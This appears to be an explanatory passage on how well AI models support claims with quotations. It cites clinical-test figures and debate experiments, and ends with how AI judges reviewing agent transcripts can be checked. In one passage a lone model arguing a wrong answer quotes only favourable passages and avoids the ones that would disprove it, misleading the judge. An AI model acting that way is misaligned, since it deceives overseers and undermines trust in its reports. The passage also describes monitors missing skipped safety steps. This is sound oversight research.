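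The quotation may also support only part of the claim. In the clinical test, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with a verified quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one example, the model recommended low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but contained nothing about when to start.

Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the text the model had read. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues had another model search for it, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had therefore mostly quoted too little, not made things up. Telling models that the quotations must cover every point in a claim helped most of them, but their quotations still left out some of the available support.

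Choosing the wrong passages can mislead a judge even if every quotation is accurate. Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong verdicts that human judges gave in their main test. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly. Often that debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations.

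The problem was worse when the judge heard from only one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were wrong in 22% of these cases, compared with 12% of debates. In 74% of the errors, the judge could not get the model to reveal the key evidence. The model quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. To the judge, this looked the same as an honest model with no contrary evidence to report. A second model that searches for contrary passages can help, as it did in the debates, but only if it finds them.

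A judge's verdict that a transcript contains nothing worrying is the hardest to check, because the judge has no passage to quote. Models can also overlook missing text, so a judge may not notice that an agent skipped a required safety step. An overseer can estimate how often a judge misses problems by adding known problems to some transcripts, removing required steps from others, and counting how many of these changes the judge reports.
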